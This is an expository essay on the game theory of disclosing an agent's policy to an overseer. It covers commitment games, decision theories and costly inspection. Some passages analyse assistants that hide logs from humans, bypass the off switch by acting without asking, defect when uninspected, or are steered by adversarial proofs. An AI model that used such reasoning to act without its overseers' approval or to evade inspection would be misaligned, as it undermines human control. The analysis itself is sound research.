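Disclosure can change the best policy even when everyone has the same payoffs. Suppose two friends each get 2 if they meet at a museum, 1 if they meet at a station and 0 if they miss each other. If each expects the other at the station, both go there. This is a poor equilibrium, but neither gains by going to the museum alone. If one friend can show the other a binding plan, the first should commit to the museum, because the other will then go there too.

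**One side's gain is the other's loss, and the overseer sees only the probabilities.** Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors. Goods worth 3 are behind the front door and goods worth 1 are behind the back door, and a thief takes whatever is behind an unwatched door. If the guard watches the front with probability q, the thief can expect 3(1 − q) from the front and q from the back. A thief who has read the guard's policy chooses the door with the higher expected value. The guard therefore sets q = 3/4, which makes the two values equal, and loses 3/4 on average. Without disclosure, the guard would also choose q = 3/4 in equilibrium. At any other value, the thief would prefer one door, and the guard would do better by always watching that one.

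This is an example of von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which implies that in a two-player zero-sum game, the best mixed strategy to reveal is also an equilibrium strategy when nothing is revealed. But if the thief can see which door the guard is watching tonight, the guard's best policy is to watch the front every night, and the loss rises to 1. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, only the simulator can benefit from simulation. The minimax result also assumes a competent opponent. A guard who knows that a particular thief always tries the front would rather watch it every night and keep that policy secret.

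Disclosure doesn't change the optimal policy when the agent's equilibrium policy is already the best commitment. The best commitment is by definition optimal when disclosed, so this case depends on whether the agent would also choose it in secret. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) gives a partial answer for two-player games without certain kinds of ties. If the best commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's best response form a Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment.

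To see why, suppose they didn't. The leader would then have a better action against the same response and could mix in a little of it without changing that response, so the original commitment wouldn't have been the best one. This is why an agent whose probabilities are visible doesn't always pick R in the commitment game. L is better against U, so the agent adds as much L as it can while the overseer still plays U. Even when the best commitment is a single action, the game may have another equilibrium in which the agent does something else, as with the friends at the station.

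Some games satisfy this condition even when the best commitment is mixed. In the security games that Conitzer describes, a defender assigns guards or patrols to targets and an attacker chooses which target to attack. The payoffs needn't be zero-sum. Dmytro Korzhyk and colleagues proved in 2011 that every best commitment for the defender is also an equilibrium strategy if a patrol that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of them. A defender who uses the best commitment therefore doesn't need to know whether the attacker has studied the patrols.

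### Publishing a rule that people can game

Many firms keep their decision rules secret because they expect people to respond to them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) give the example of Fair Isaac, which withholds its exact credit-scoring formula to make it harder to game. Their paper, *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, models a firm that uses an algorithm to hire workers and can either publish it or keep it secret.

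The firm can't directly observe which applicants are more talented, but it can observe two features of each applicant. The causal feature makes a worker more productive, as a relevant course might, and talented applicants can improve it more easily. The correlational feature is only a sign of talent, and anyone who knows that it counts can acquire it with almost no effort.

While the algorithm is secret, applicants don't know which correlational feature the firm uses, so the feature still helps identify talent. Once the firm publishes the algorithm, less talented applicants acquire the feature too. It no longer helps identify talent, so a firm that relied on it needs a different rule. But talented applicants also have to work harder on the causal feature to stand out. If that feature is much easier for them to acquire than for less talented applicants, the firm can end up hiring only talented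 workers. If it is only slightly easier, both groups may work on it, and the average worker the firm hires may be more productive than before.

Wang and colleagues use Nash equilibrium for both the secret and the published algorithm, so the firm's gain from publishing doesn't come from moving first. Much of this gain comes from leaving applicants worse off. In most cases where the firm prefers to publish, applicants would prefer it not to, although under some conditions both sides gain.

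### Assistants that share the human's goals

AI safety researchers often study an assistance game, in which a human and an AI assistant have the same payoffs but only the human knows what they are. The argument about shared payoffs implies that an assistant already playing its part in the best joint plan has no reason to change its policy when the human can read it, although that plan can still look alarming.

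Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study games in which a human and an assistant each see only part of the world. They define an action as interfering with the human's observations if another action would have the same effects but give the human more information. They prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes take such actions, even when the human plays optimally, because this can be its only way to communicate what it knows.

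Suppose, for example, that an assistant can tell whether a program is malicious but can communicate only by showing or hiding the program's log. It might hide the log exactly when the program is malicious. A human who knows this policy will treat a missing log as a warning, while one who doesn't may run the program without seeing the log. Disclosing the policy lets the human understand what a missing log means, even though the assistant still withholds the information in it.

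Emmons and colleagues show that a human who knows the game and the assistant's fixed policy can always form calibrated beliefs about the world, meaning that the probabilities they assign match how often things turn out to be true. Interference may leave the human less certain, but it doesn't mislead them. If the assistant revises its policy between rounds, the human also needs to know the rule it uses to make those revisions.

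The researchers also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without it. The assistant sometimes hides logs, but the human learns something from its policy as a whole that they wouldn't learn if it always showed the log. An overseer who checks individual actions would therefore flag this assistant, but one who checks the whole policy wouldn't need to.

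The human's limitations can give the assistant other reasons to interfere. If the human considers only the immediate results of each decision, the assistant may withhold information to find out what the human prefers. It has no such reason if the human plays optimally or can tell the assistant their preferences directly. If the human makes more mistakes when given complete information, the assistant may withhold some of it to make the decision easier.

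### Deferring to a better-informed human

A similar problem arises when an overseer wants the assistant to ask before acting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that can act, shut itself down, or wait for a human who may let it act or switch it off. The assistant and the human share payoffs. Earlier work had shown that the assistant has no reason to avoid the off switch if the human is rational and knows everything the assistant knows. In this version of the game, each can know things the other doesn't.

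In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the code for deleting the files is legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it pays 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
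|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from the request. Running the code yields an average of −1 on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the human refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The assistant's best plan is to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. When asked, the human still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, but the assistant now gains the +3 from legacy code on 1.0, which raises the average payoff to 7/4.

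This policy is optimal when disclosed, but it bypasses the off switch half the time. A human who isn't sure that the assistant shares their goals might reasonably prefer an assistant that always asks, and accept a loss of 3/4.

Garber and colleagues prove that an optimal assistant can always defer if its observations add nothing to the human's, and need never defer if the human's add nothing to its own. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the optimal assistant defer less. A variant of the file example shows one way in which this can happen. Suppose there is a third possibility, that the human still needs the files, and that the six combinations are equally likely:

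| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Files still needed** | −1 | −1 |
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −4 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

At first, the human knows whether they need the files but not which version they have. The best plan is for the assistant to always ask and for the human to agree unless they need the files. This plan has an average payoff of 1/2. If the assistant ran legacy code without asking, it would sometimes delete files the human needed and gain nothing.

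Suppose the human also learns the version. If the assistant still always asks, the human refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1/2 on average, and this policy yields 2/3 on average. The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking. The human then knows that any request concerns modern code and agrees only on version 2.0. This raises the average to 1, which is better than when the human didn't know the version, but the human has fewer chances to refuse.

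Learning more hurt the overseer in the commitment game, but it can't do so here under optimal play, because the two sides have the same payoffs. An overseer who measures safety by how often the assistant asks could still mistake the improvement for a failure. Garber and colleagues assume that asking carries no penalty, that the players interact only once and that the human is rational, so their results may not hold for a busy or careless overseer.

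### Announcing the intended policy

A designer might instead give the assistant an objective under which it gains from being predictable. Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that an AI system maximise a measure of human power. The measure depends on how many possible goals people could achieve and how reliably, so the system doesn't need to know which goals people actually have.

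Suppose the system can bind itself to a policy before a human acts. Heitzig and Potham argue that its best choice is to commit to the policy it would have followed anyway. The human can then plan around what the system will actually do instead of a guess, so a perfectly rational human with correct beliefs can achieve each goal at least as reliably as before. Human power therefore can't fall and usually rises.

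This shows that committing to the intended policy is at least as good as making no commitment. Heitzig and Potham also claim that it is at least as good as committing to any other policy, but their proof doesn't seem to establish this. Suppose the human is certain to achieve a goal if they meet the system at a museum, but has only a 50% chance if they meet it at a station. If the human expects the system at the station, they will go there, so the system should intend to go there too. Committing to this intended policy changes nothing, but committing to the museum would bring the human there and make success certain. For the claim to hold, the intended policy has to be part of the best joint plan, as with the two friends.

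The result also assumes that the system maximises its objective fully, that there is only one human, and that the human's goals don't depend on whether the system commits. Heitzig and Potham expect that such a system, if it dealt with several people, might sometimes mislead them about one another's behaviour when correct beliefs would make them less able to achieve their goals. They also note that the system usually won't be able to communicate every detail of a complicated policy.

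### Watching experts

The overseers in these models care about what the agent will do, whereas an employer often wants to find out how good an expert is. This creates another way for observation to change behaviour. Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) is the best-known study of the problem. According to Liu's *Motivating Careerists* (2026), Prat showed that an employer who already sees the results of an expert's decisions can be worse off if they also see the decisions.

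An invented example shows how this can happen. Each month the market is quiet with probability 70% and falls with probability 30%, and an adviser recommends holding or selling. Half of advisers are skilled, which means they get a warning before every fall and at no other time. The rest get a warning before 90% of falls, but also in 70% of quiet months. Advisers don't know which kind they are, and they want their clients to think they are skilled.

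After a warning, the chance of a fall is about 54%, so selling is right slightly more often than not. Advisers who follow their warnings are right 74% of the time, compared with 70% for those who always recommend holding.

If the client learns only whether the advice was right, advisers follow their warnings, because being right is the only way to look skilled. If the client also sees the recommendation and advisers still follow their warnings, a correct recommendation to hold is stronger evidence of skill than a correct recommendation to sell, because unskilled advisers raise so many false alarms. The chance that the adviser is skilled is 77% after a correct recommendation to hold, but only 53% after a correct recommendation to sell. A wrong recommendation proves that the adviser is unskilled.

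An adviser who gets a warning can now expect a reputation of 0.54 × 0.53, or about 0.28, from recommending selling, and 0.46 × 0.77, or about 0.36, from recommending holding. Holding is better for the adviser's reputation even though it is more likely to be wrong. Advisers therefore always recommend holding, and the client gets advice that is right 70% of the time instead of 74%.

For this to happen, the action must reveal something about the expert that the result doesn't. Liu writes that Prat's result depends on this condition, as does a similar one that Justin Fox and Richard Van Weelden published in 2012. The expert must also care about reputation, and the employer must be unable to commit to how they will reward the expert. In models where the employer can commit to a contract, such as Bengt Holmström's 1979 model, more information about actions usually helps, because the employer can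 leave out of the contract anything that would create bad incentives. Like the overseer in the commitment game, the client in the example can't promise to ignore what they see.

In Liu's own model, the outcome also depends on which actions a superior sees. An official chooses whether to attempt a reform and how much effort to put into it, and the superior then decides whether to keep the official. The superior always sees whether the official chose reform. A superior who sees neither the effort nor the result does worst. One who sees only the result can credibly reward success, because success suggests that the official shares the superior's aims. A superior who also sees the effort may want to keep an official who worked hard and failed, which weakens the penalty for failure. But some officials will then work hard to be seen working hard, so either arrangement can be better for the superior.

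In the market example, the client could avoid the problem by reading the adviser's whole policy in advance and making it binding. An adviser who has already received a warning can protect their reputation by ignoring it, but no policy chosen before a warning arrives can improve their reputation on average. Half of all advisers are skilled, so if the client knows the policy and interprets the evidence correctly, their estimate of the probability that the adviser is skilled must average 50% under any policy. If this average is all that matters to the adviser about their reputation, they gain nothing from conforming, and any concern for being right makes following the warnings the better policy. A human adviser would find it hard to prove that they were bound to a policy, but a program's designer could do it by showing the client the code and proving that this code is what runs.

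## Decision theories and agents that know they are predicted

A program that its designer has bound to a policy will follow that policy however the overseer responds. Many agents instead choose each action when the time comes, by comparing what would follow from each option. An overseer who reads such an agent must predict what it will choose after the overseer has responded and can't take the response back. That choice depends on the agent's decision theory, the rule it uses to work out the consequences of each action.

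### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's version, from *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the payment, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent is lying about whether it will pay. For the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

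An agent that would pay gets the lift 99% of the time, so its average loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent that wouldn't pay gets the lift only when the driver makes a mistake, and loses $990,000 on average. Paying is the better policy if the driver predicts correctly more than about 50.03% of the time.

Now suppose the agent has reached the city. Three decision theories give it this advice:

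- Causal decision theory compares what each action would cause. Paying causes the loss of $1,000 and can't affect a lift that is already over, so the agent keeps the money.
- Evidential decision theory compares how good the news of each action would be, given what the agent knows. The agent knows it is safe, so paying is only the news that it is $1,000 poorer, and again it keeps the money.
- Functional decision theory treats the choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best, allowing for everything that depends on that function. The driver's judgement depended on what the function outputs in the city. An output of "keep the money" therefore goes with being left in the desert, so the agent pays.

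Yudkowsky and Soares compare the functional agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. The agent doesn't believe that paying sends a signal back in time.

Before the driver has judged the agent, all three theories favour being an agent that pays. A causal or evidential agent that could bind itself to paying at that point would pay up to $979,010 to do so, which is the difference between the two average losses. The functional agent would pay nothing to bind itself, because it will pay the driver anyway.

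### The transparent Newcomb problem

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969. One box visibly contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in the closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. A causal agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change their contents. An evidential agent takes only the closed box because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million.

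In Gary Drescher's 2006 variant, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 when it sees both boxes full. An evidential agent that sees the million learns nothing more from its own choice, so it takes both boxes, as the causal agent does. The functional agent still leaves the $1,000.

If every agent takes the $1,000 when the second box is empty, an agent that leaves the $1,000 when both boxes are full averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, and one that takes both boxes averages 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

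Whether an agent would pay to commit to leaving the $1,000 depends on when it is offered the chance. The table covers the case where the predictor can foresee how the agent will respond to the offer.

| | Offer before the prediction | Offer after the prediction, before the agent looks | Choice on seeing both boxes full |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | Accepts | Refuses | Takes both |
| **Evidential** | Accepts | Accepts | Takes both |
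| **Functional** | Has no need of it | Has no need of it | Leaves the $1,000 |

The causal agent refuses the later offer because binding itself can no longer change what is in the box. The evidential agent accepts because binding itself would be good evidence that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold, since it expects to be worse off if it looks.

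### Acting as one would have committed to act

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace it to two ideas. The first is policy selection, in which the agent picks the best complete policy without considering its observations, then looks up what that policy prescribes for those observations. The second is that when the agent imagines its algorithm giving a different output, it should imagine every copy and every accurate prediction of the algorithm changing too. Functional decision theory uses the same two ideas.

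Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such an agent needs no commitment device. They argue that if it is rational to commit to an action in advance, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had committed. Committing takes foresight and often money, and the agent needs neither if it does what it would have committed to do. In the terms used earlier for disclosed policies, the agent maximises a(π, r(π)) from the start instead of treating the overseer's response as fixed.

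Following the policy it would have chosen in advance can help an agent even when nobody has read its code. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a game in which a player draws a high or low card with equal probability and may show it. An opponent then states a probability p that the card is high, and the player loses p² dollars. Showing a low card reduces the loss to zero, so a player who decides after looking will show it. But the opponent can then infer that a hidden card is high, which makes the average loss 50 cents. If the player never shows the card, the opponent states p = 1/2 and the player loses 25 cents every time. An updateless player hides even a low card, because that is the policy it would have chosen before the draw.

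Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal agent would rewrite itself to get the same results, but only for predictions that have not yet been made. Before being copied, a causal agent that will face its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma would rewrite itself to cooperate, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0. After the copying, it would refuse, because changing itself would no longer change the copy.

So it matters when an overseer obtained the code. In another of their examples, a blackmailer has the original code of a causal agent and can predict from it how the agent will later rewrite itself. The blackmailer threatens to release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but makes the threat only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent could rewrite itself to refuse, and an agent that reliably did so would never face the threat. But the causal agent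 reasons that the prediction depends on its old code, which it can no longer affect, so it leaves itself open to blackmail. It might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

A functional agent refuses blackmail of this kind if the blackmailer is accurate enough. Suppose that paying costs $1,000 and that refusing after a threat has been made costs $1,000,000. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens a fraction e of the agents that would refuse, refusing costs $1,000,000 × e on average. Refusing is therefore the better policy only when e is below 0.1%.

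Under functional decision theory, an agent's policy depends on whether anyone reads it. A functional hitchhiker pays for a ride out of the desert if the driver can read it, and keeps the money if the driver decided by tossing a coin. A causal hitchhiker keeps the money in both cases, so a driver who can read it leaves it in the desert. The functional agent's advantage is that its designer has no reason to revise its policy when disclosing it, as long as the agent already had accurate beliefs about who would read it and how well.

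The agent also has to convince the overseer. Following functional decision theory can replace a device that binds the agent, but it doesn't show the driver which theory the agent follows. Demski and Garrabrant point out that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation, but a realistic agent will think of possibilities that its earlier self had no policy for.

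### Is the later act rational?

Causal decision theorists accept that agents who would pay the driver do better. Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, David Lewis in 1981 and James Joyce in 1999 argued that problems like Newcomb's reward people for being irrational. On this view, the driver rewards a disposition to pay, which may be useful to have, but acting on it once the agent is in the city only loses $1,000.

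In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a blackmail victim who can escape ruin by paying $1 and is certain never to face a similar choice. He thinks the victim should obviously pay. Functional decision theory recommends refusing because agents who refuse rarely face blackmail, but this victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards an action, however the agent arrives at it. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem, and claim that functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems when the agent's beliefs are accurate. They concede that fairness is hard to define. For example, someone could punish every agent that acts as a particular follower of functional decision theory would. That follower could never avoid the punishment,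 even though it depends only on actions.

Schwarz objects that whether the causal or the functional agent does better depends on which agents we count. Among agents who already face the blackmailer, the causal agent loses $1 and the functional agent is ruined. Over a lifetime, the functional agent may do better because it receives fewer threats. Schwarz agrees that an engineer would care about the lifetime total, but thinks the engineer could instead build a causal agent with different values. One that hated giving in to threats would refuse to pay. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one that valued the other player's payoff as much as its own would value cooperating at 4 and defecting at 2 against a cooperator, and at 2 and 0 against a defector. It would always cooperate, although a defector could exploit it.

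MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that an agent who knows exactly what each action will lead to should take the one with the best outcome. In his counterexample, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if taken, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, even though the agent can see the bomb.

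Defenders of the theory judge the policy instead of the single act. An agent that goes left saves $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion, which is worth it unless dying is as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars. They also argue that MacAskill's principle rules out sensible bets. Suppose a predictor flips a coin and asks for $1 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she pays $2, but only to agents she predicts would have paid her after tails. An agent that follows MacAskill's principle would keep its dollar after tails, so it never wins anything. An agent that would pay gains an average of 50 cents a bet.

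Another of MacAskill's objections matters more to an overseer. Suppose Scottish people tend to leave the $1,000 and English people tend to take it, and the predictor bases her prediction only on the agent's nationality. She isn't modelling the agent's reasoning, so on the most natural reading of the theory, a functional agent will treat her prediction as merely correlated with its choice and take both boxes. Similarly, it might keep a promise to an overseer who has analysed its code but break one to an overseer who relied on statistics about similar agents. MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm, because the answer depends on how we interpret their outputs. This objection seems less serious for software if both parties agree on what its inputs and outputs mean.

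*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and recasts it as a question about commitment. An exchange in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* shows how much the debate depends on definitions. A critic holds that decision theory is about which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI, and a reader replies that this wins the argument by definition.

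A designer can mostly avoid the dispute. Soares and Fallenstein note that even causal decision theory recommends building agents that refuse blackmail, provided the designer chooses before the blackmailer makes a prediction. The theories differ on what an agent should do if it has to choose for itself after someone has predicted its choice.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

David Gauthier applied a similar argument to people in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He was answering the Foole in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Gauthier calls someone who always takes the action with the highest payoff a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people they recognise as constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else.

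If everyone's disposition were obvious, two constrained maximisers would get 2 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a straightforward maximiser would always get 0. Gauthier thought people were translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser that meets a straightforward one mistakenly cooperates with probability q.

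A constrained maximiser then gets 2 with probability rp and −1 with probability (1 − r)q, for an average of

2rp − (1 − r)q.

A straightforward maximiser gets 3 when it deceives a constrained one and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3rq. Constraint therefore pays when 2rp > 3rq + (1 − r)q, which is the same as

p/q > 3/2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

If half the population is constrained, recognition (p) must be more than twice as likely as deception (q) for constrained maximisers to do better than straightforward ones. For example, if p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, constrained maximisers average 0.65 and straightforward ones 0.45. If q rises to 0.5, the averages become 0.55 and 0.75. The ratio of p to q must exceed 6 when one person in ten is constrained and 51 when one in a hundred is, because a rare constrained maximiser has many chances to be deceived and few to cooperate. FairBot avoids the problem because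 it relies on a sound proof system and so is never deceived, which makes q 0.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the model to allow for accidental exploitation but still finds the argument flawed. He argues that it works only for one actor joining a population of simple rule-followers, because it treats r as fixed. Among rational actors, r depends on what everyone else chooses.

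A partial reply is that r is 1 when everyone else is constrained, so universal constraint is an equilibrium between the two dispositions as long as p/q is above 3/2. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, since a lone constrained maximiser among straightforward ones gets −q instead of 0. Constraint can therefore last among rational actors, but the reply doesn't show that they will arrive at it. The result also covers only two dispositions, and a third that was better at imitating constrained maximisers would raise q.

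The causal decision theorist's objection also applies to Gauthier's view, because a constrained maximiser could gain by defecting once its partner has cooperated. Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

### The five-and-ten problem

Functional decision theory requires an agent to consider what would happen if a function gave an output that it doesn't give. Schwarz complains that nobody has a good account of how to suppose a mathematical falsehood, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that working out what depends on such an output is perhaps their largest open problem. One approach is for the agent to prove what follows from each action and choose the action with the best provable result.

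Demski and Garrabrant show how this can fail when an agent has to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. Here is a version of their program, in which the payoff is simply the note the agent takes:

```
def agent():
    search for a proof, for some x greater than y, of
            "if agent() = 5 then payoff() = x, and
             if agent() = 10 then payoff() = y"
    if the search finds one:
        return 5
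    return 10

def payoff():
    return agent()
```

The agent can end up taking the $5, even though no such proof seems possible and it should therefore take the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0". If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof, which the agent finds if it searches for long enough.

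Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking it would yield nothing, and it can prove this only because it rejects the $10. More generally, an agent that can prove which action it will take can prove anything about the other actions.

An agent that compares all the actions and tries the shortest proofs first will take the $10, since the correct proofs are very short. But if someone replaces the payoff program with one that provably gives the same outputs but is harder to analyse, the correct proofs become longer while the spurious one stays about the same length. The agent may then find the spurious proof first and act differently, even though the program's outputs haven't changed. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds that if an agent obeys proofs about its own actions, an adversary could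 get it to take any action by presenting it with a suitable proof.

Making the agent slightly uncertain about its actions doesn't solve the problem. It might avoid a good but unusual option because it believes it would choose that option only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It could instead occasionally try each action at random to learn the real consequences, but Demski and Garrabrant show that this can mislead it about an overseer. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may hire it despite a small chance of random theft, so the agent learns that stealing is profitable, even though the interviewer wouldn't hire it if its policy were to steal regularly.

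### What the overseer can prove and the agent cannot

The repair is to make the agent act against any proof that it will avoid an action. Before it compares payoffs, it runs through its options, and if it finds a proof that it won't take one of them, it takes that one:

```
def repaired_agent():
    for action in [5, 10]:
        if PA proves "repaired_agent() does not return action":
            return action
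    for amount in [10, 5, 0]:
        for action in [5, 10]:
            if PA proves "if repaired_agent() returns action,
                          the payoff is amount":
                return action
```

Like FairBot, this program is an idealisation with no limit on its searches. The second loop resembles an algorithm that Soares and Fallenstein give for updateless decision theory.

If Peano Arithmetic (PA) is sound, the first loop never finds anything, because a proof that the agent won't take a note would lead the agent to take it, making the proven statement false. This also rules out the spurious proof that taking the $10 yields nothing. PA can prove that taking the $10 yields $10, so if it could also prove that taking the $10 yields nothing, it could prove that the agent won't take the $10, and no such proof exists. The second loop therefore finds the correct proof about the $10,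 and the agent takes it.

The drawback is that the agent can't prove in PA what it will do, although it certainly takes the $10. If PA could prove that the agent takes the $10, it could also prove that the agent doesn't take the $5, and the first loop would then make the agent take the $5.

An overseer can prove what the agent will choose by adding the axiom that whatever PA proves about the agent's action is true. The overseer reasons as above that the first loop finds nothing and that the second can't find a proof that taking the $5 yields $10, so the agent must return 10. The overseer's proof doesn't make the $10 look worthless to the agent, because the agent acts only on proofs in PA. PrudentBot's second check depended on a similar gap between proof systems. If the agent also searched with the overseer's stronger axioms, the overseer would need even stronger ones.

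If an agent's proof search is limited, an overseer can verify its choice with a larger proof budget instead of stronger axioms. The agent can't find a proof of its own choice within its limit, but an overseer with enough time can run the agent to the end and use the record of the run as the proof. There may also be a shortcut. According to *A primer on provability logic*, Vladimir Slepnev proposed writing updateless decision theory in the logic that Barasz and colleagues used to compute matches between modal agents. The primer leaves open whether the same technique would work efficiently here.

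As in the commitment game, being able to predict the other side can be a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a person and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person knows that the agent can predict them perfectly, so they write 9. The agent proves this and writes 1, the best it can do, so the person has become the leader and the agent the follower.

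## Overseers who must pay to inspect

Most of the overseers discussed so far have learned about an agent's policy without any effort. In practice, someone has to read the code or build a sandbox and run the program in it, so the overseer must decide whether inspection is worth the effort. If she sometimes doesn't inspect, the agent's designer can gamble that she won't.

### The trust game with inspection

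Kovařík and colleagues study this problem with simulation games. A simulation game is an ordinary two-player game in which the overseer can also pay a cost c to learn what the agent will do, then choose her best response. The agent can't tell whether she has paid, or can't react if she has.

Suppose Alice can hire a programmer for $7,000 to run Bobble's assistant in a sandbox. If she does, she trusts the assistant only if it is going to cooperate. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

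| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Inspect** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice's assistant, Bobble, were certain to cooperate, she could save 7 by trusting it without inspecting. But if she never inspected, Bobble would defect and get 150. In an equilibrium with inspection, both therefore have to randomise.

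Let d be the probability that the assistant defects. Alice expects 25(1 − d) − 100d from trusting blindly and 25(1 − d) − 7 from inspecting. She is willing to mix the two only if these payoffs are equal, so 100d = 7 and d is 7%.

If Alice trusts blindly with probability t and inspects otherwise, cooperating gives Bobble 25 either way, while defecting gives it 150t on average. These are equal when t = 1/6, so Alice inspects with probability 5/6.

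Alice's average payoff is 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25, and Bobble's is 25. Without inspection, both would get 0. Alice still loses her savings when the assistant defects and she hasn't inspected, which happens about 1.2% of the time.

In other equilibria, Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, so Alice walks out without inspecting. An inspection would find a cooperative assistant at most 28% of the time, so its expected benefit would be at most 28% of 25, or 7, which is what it costs. The option to inspect therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

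### What happens when inspection gets cheaper

It seems natural that Alice would inspect more often if inspection were cheaper. But if she inspected more than 5/6 of the time, Bobble would always cooperate, and she would be wasting her money. Her inspection rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs, which don't include the cost of inspection. What changes is Bobble's behaviour, because Alice is willing to mix only if 100d = c:

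| Cost of inspection | Alice inspects | Bobble defects | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5/6 | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |
| 7 | 5/6 | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 1 | 5/6 | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. As the cost changes, the overseer's strategy stays constant and the agent's changes linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium can change abruptly. In this game, the abrupt change happens at a cost of 20, above which Alice never inspects. To make her inspect more often, we would have to change Bobble's temptation. For example, she would inspect 90% of the time if it could steal 250 instead of 150.

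Bobble gets 25 at every cost in the table. It therefore has a strong reason to lower the inspection cost enough for Alice to consider its assistant, but no reason to spend anything on reducing the cost from 7 to 1, even though that would be worth 7.5 to Alice.

Bobble probably can't eliminate the cost by paying for the inspection either. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) point out in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that an overseer who receives such a subsidy will be tempted to check less carefully and keep some of the money.

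### Who gains from inspection

Alice and Bobble both gain because only a lack of trust stops them from cooperating. The 2023 paper defines a generalised trust game as one in which both sides would do better than in any Nash equilibrium if the overseer could see the agent commit to a single action. Setting aside certain ties, Kovařík and colleagues prove that if inspection reduces the overseer's payoff by a small enough amount, every such game has an equilibrium with inspection that both sides prefer to any equilibrium without it.

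In other games, one side can end up worse off. This can happen to the agent in a zero-sum game, and to the overseer in the commitment game even when inspection is free and optional.

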